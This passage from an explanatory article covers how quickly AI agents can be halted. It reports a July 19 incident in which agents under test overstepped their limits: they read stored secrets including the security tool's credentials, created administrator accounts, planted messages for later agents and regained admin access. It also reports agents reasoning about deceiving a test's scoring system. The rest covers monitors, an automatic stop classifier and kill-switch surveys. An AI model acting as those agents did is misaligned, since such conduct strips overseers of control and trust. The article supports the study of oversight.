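Even on July 19, the halt was slow. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and staff began stopping the tests more than five hours later, at 17:37. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. Responders then had to remove 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disable 311 places where agents had been leaving messages. Some of the agents active that day came from a different model than earlier agents and had regained administrator access with material those agents left behind.

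### Would the new monitoring have helped?

OpenAI's claim that its new monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in is plausible, because the agents wrote very openly in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's scoring system. But the June 27 alert gave a longer warning, two weeks, and OpenAI had no rule then about what to do when unsure. Its new 30-minute limit supplies one. The company is also building a tool that can halt every test of a given kind at once, and a system that ends a test if nobody answers the alert. These two changes address the slow halt on July 19, which earlier warning alone would not.

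### Anthropic's automatic stop

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an automatic stop for agents under test. A classifier checks whether a model is aggressively probing or trying to escape its test environment, or has unexpectedly gained internet access. If so, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. The agent stops without waiting for a person to decide, which avoids the delays OpenAI had in June and July. The classifier might not catch every unwanted action, though. For example, an agent allowed to browse the web during a test could send false information through a form on a public website without escaping or gaining unexpected access.

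Anthropic also ran monitors over the records of recent tests. In tests run inside its isolation software, it found no model that had broken out to reach outside resources. It did find that models had exploited mistakes staff had made in setting up the isolation, though without compromising any outside system. Reviewing old records is a slow way to find faults, but it can reveal incidents that nobody thought to look for at the time.

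### What organisations say they can stop

OpenAI and Anthropic have security teams, detailed records and direct control over their models. Most organisations that deploy agents have much less, and the evidence about them comes mainly from surveys.

In the European part of ISACA's poll, 59% of 681 professionals didn't know how long their organisation would take to halt an AI system during a security incident, according to Compare the Cloud's *Most European Organisations Cannot Say How Quickly They Could Shut Down*. Another 21% said it could do so within half an hour. Only 42% were confident that they could investigate a serious AI failure and explain it to their leaders or regulators, and 11% were completely confident. An organisation that can't explain a failure will struggle to show that it has fixed the system before restarting it.

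In an April and May 2026 survey by Writer, a company that sells AI software to businesses, 35% of respondents believed their organisation couldn't shut down a rogue agent. Articles about kill switches often repeat this as the share of organisations that can't. The true share could be higher or lower, because respondents who have never tried to stop an agent may not know about a switch that exists, or may count on one that doesn't work.

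Banks may be worse prepared than that. An American Banker article is headlined *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*. It recalls a failure at the trading firm Knight Capital in August 2012, when a software update accidentally reactivated an old program that lacked the necessary safety limits. The program made millions of mistaken trades, buying high and selling low. It wasn't an AI agent, but a bank with a faulty trading agent would have just as little time to stop it.

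Many organisations have stopped an AI agent. Sinch, which sells communications software, surveyed 2,527 senior decision-makers in ten countries. The University of Georgia's *Three in four large enterprises have rolled back AI agents* reports that 74% of enterprises had rolled back or shut down a customer-facing agent after deploying it. The figure was 81% among those with the most developed rules for managing AI. Those organisations may use more agents, but they may also be better at noticing faults and more willing to act on them, in which case a high rate of shutdowns is partly a good sign.

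The Sinch and Writer results are compatible, because an organisation can withdraw an agent over several days and still be unable to halt it in an emergency. The most common reason for a rollback was exposure of customer data, which suggests that many of these stops came after the damage. In 16% of cases, the organisation rolled the agent back because it couldn't work out what had gone wrong. Stopping was the right response, and Bruggeman and others want a switch that can be used in this situation, before anyone has diagnosed the fault.

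A deployer's ability to stop an agent also depends on what its developer provides and discloses. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer and colleagues (2026) collected public information on 30 prominent agents and asked the developers for corrections. They found no published results of internal safety tests for 25 of the agents, and no information about outside testing for 23. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, so these numbers measure disclosure, not safety. An undisclosed test is still of little use to a buyer such as the kettle shop, but the shop can ask the developer how to stop the agent and try that method before the agent can pay anyone.
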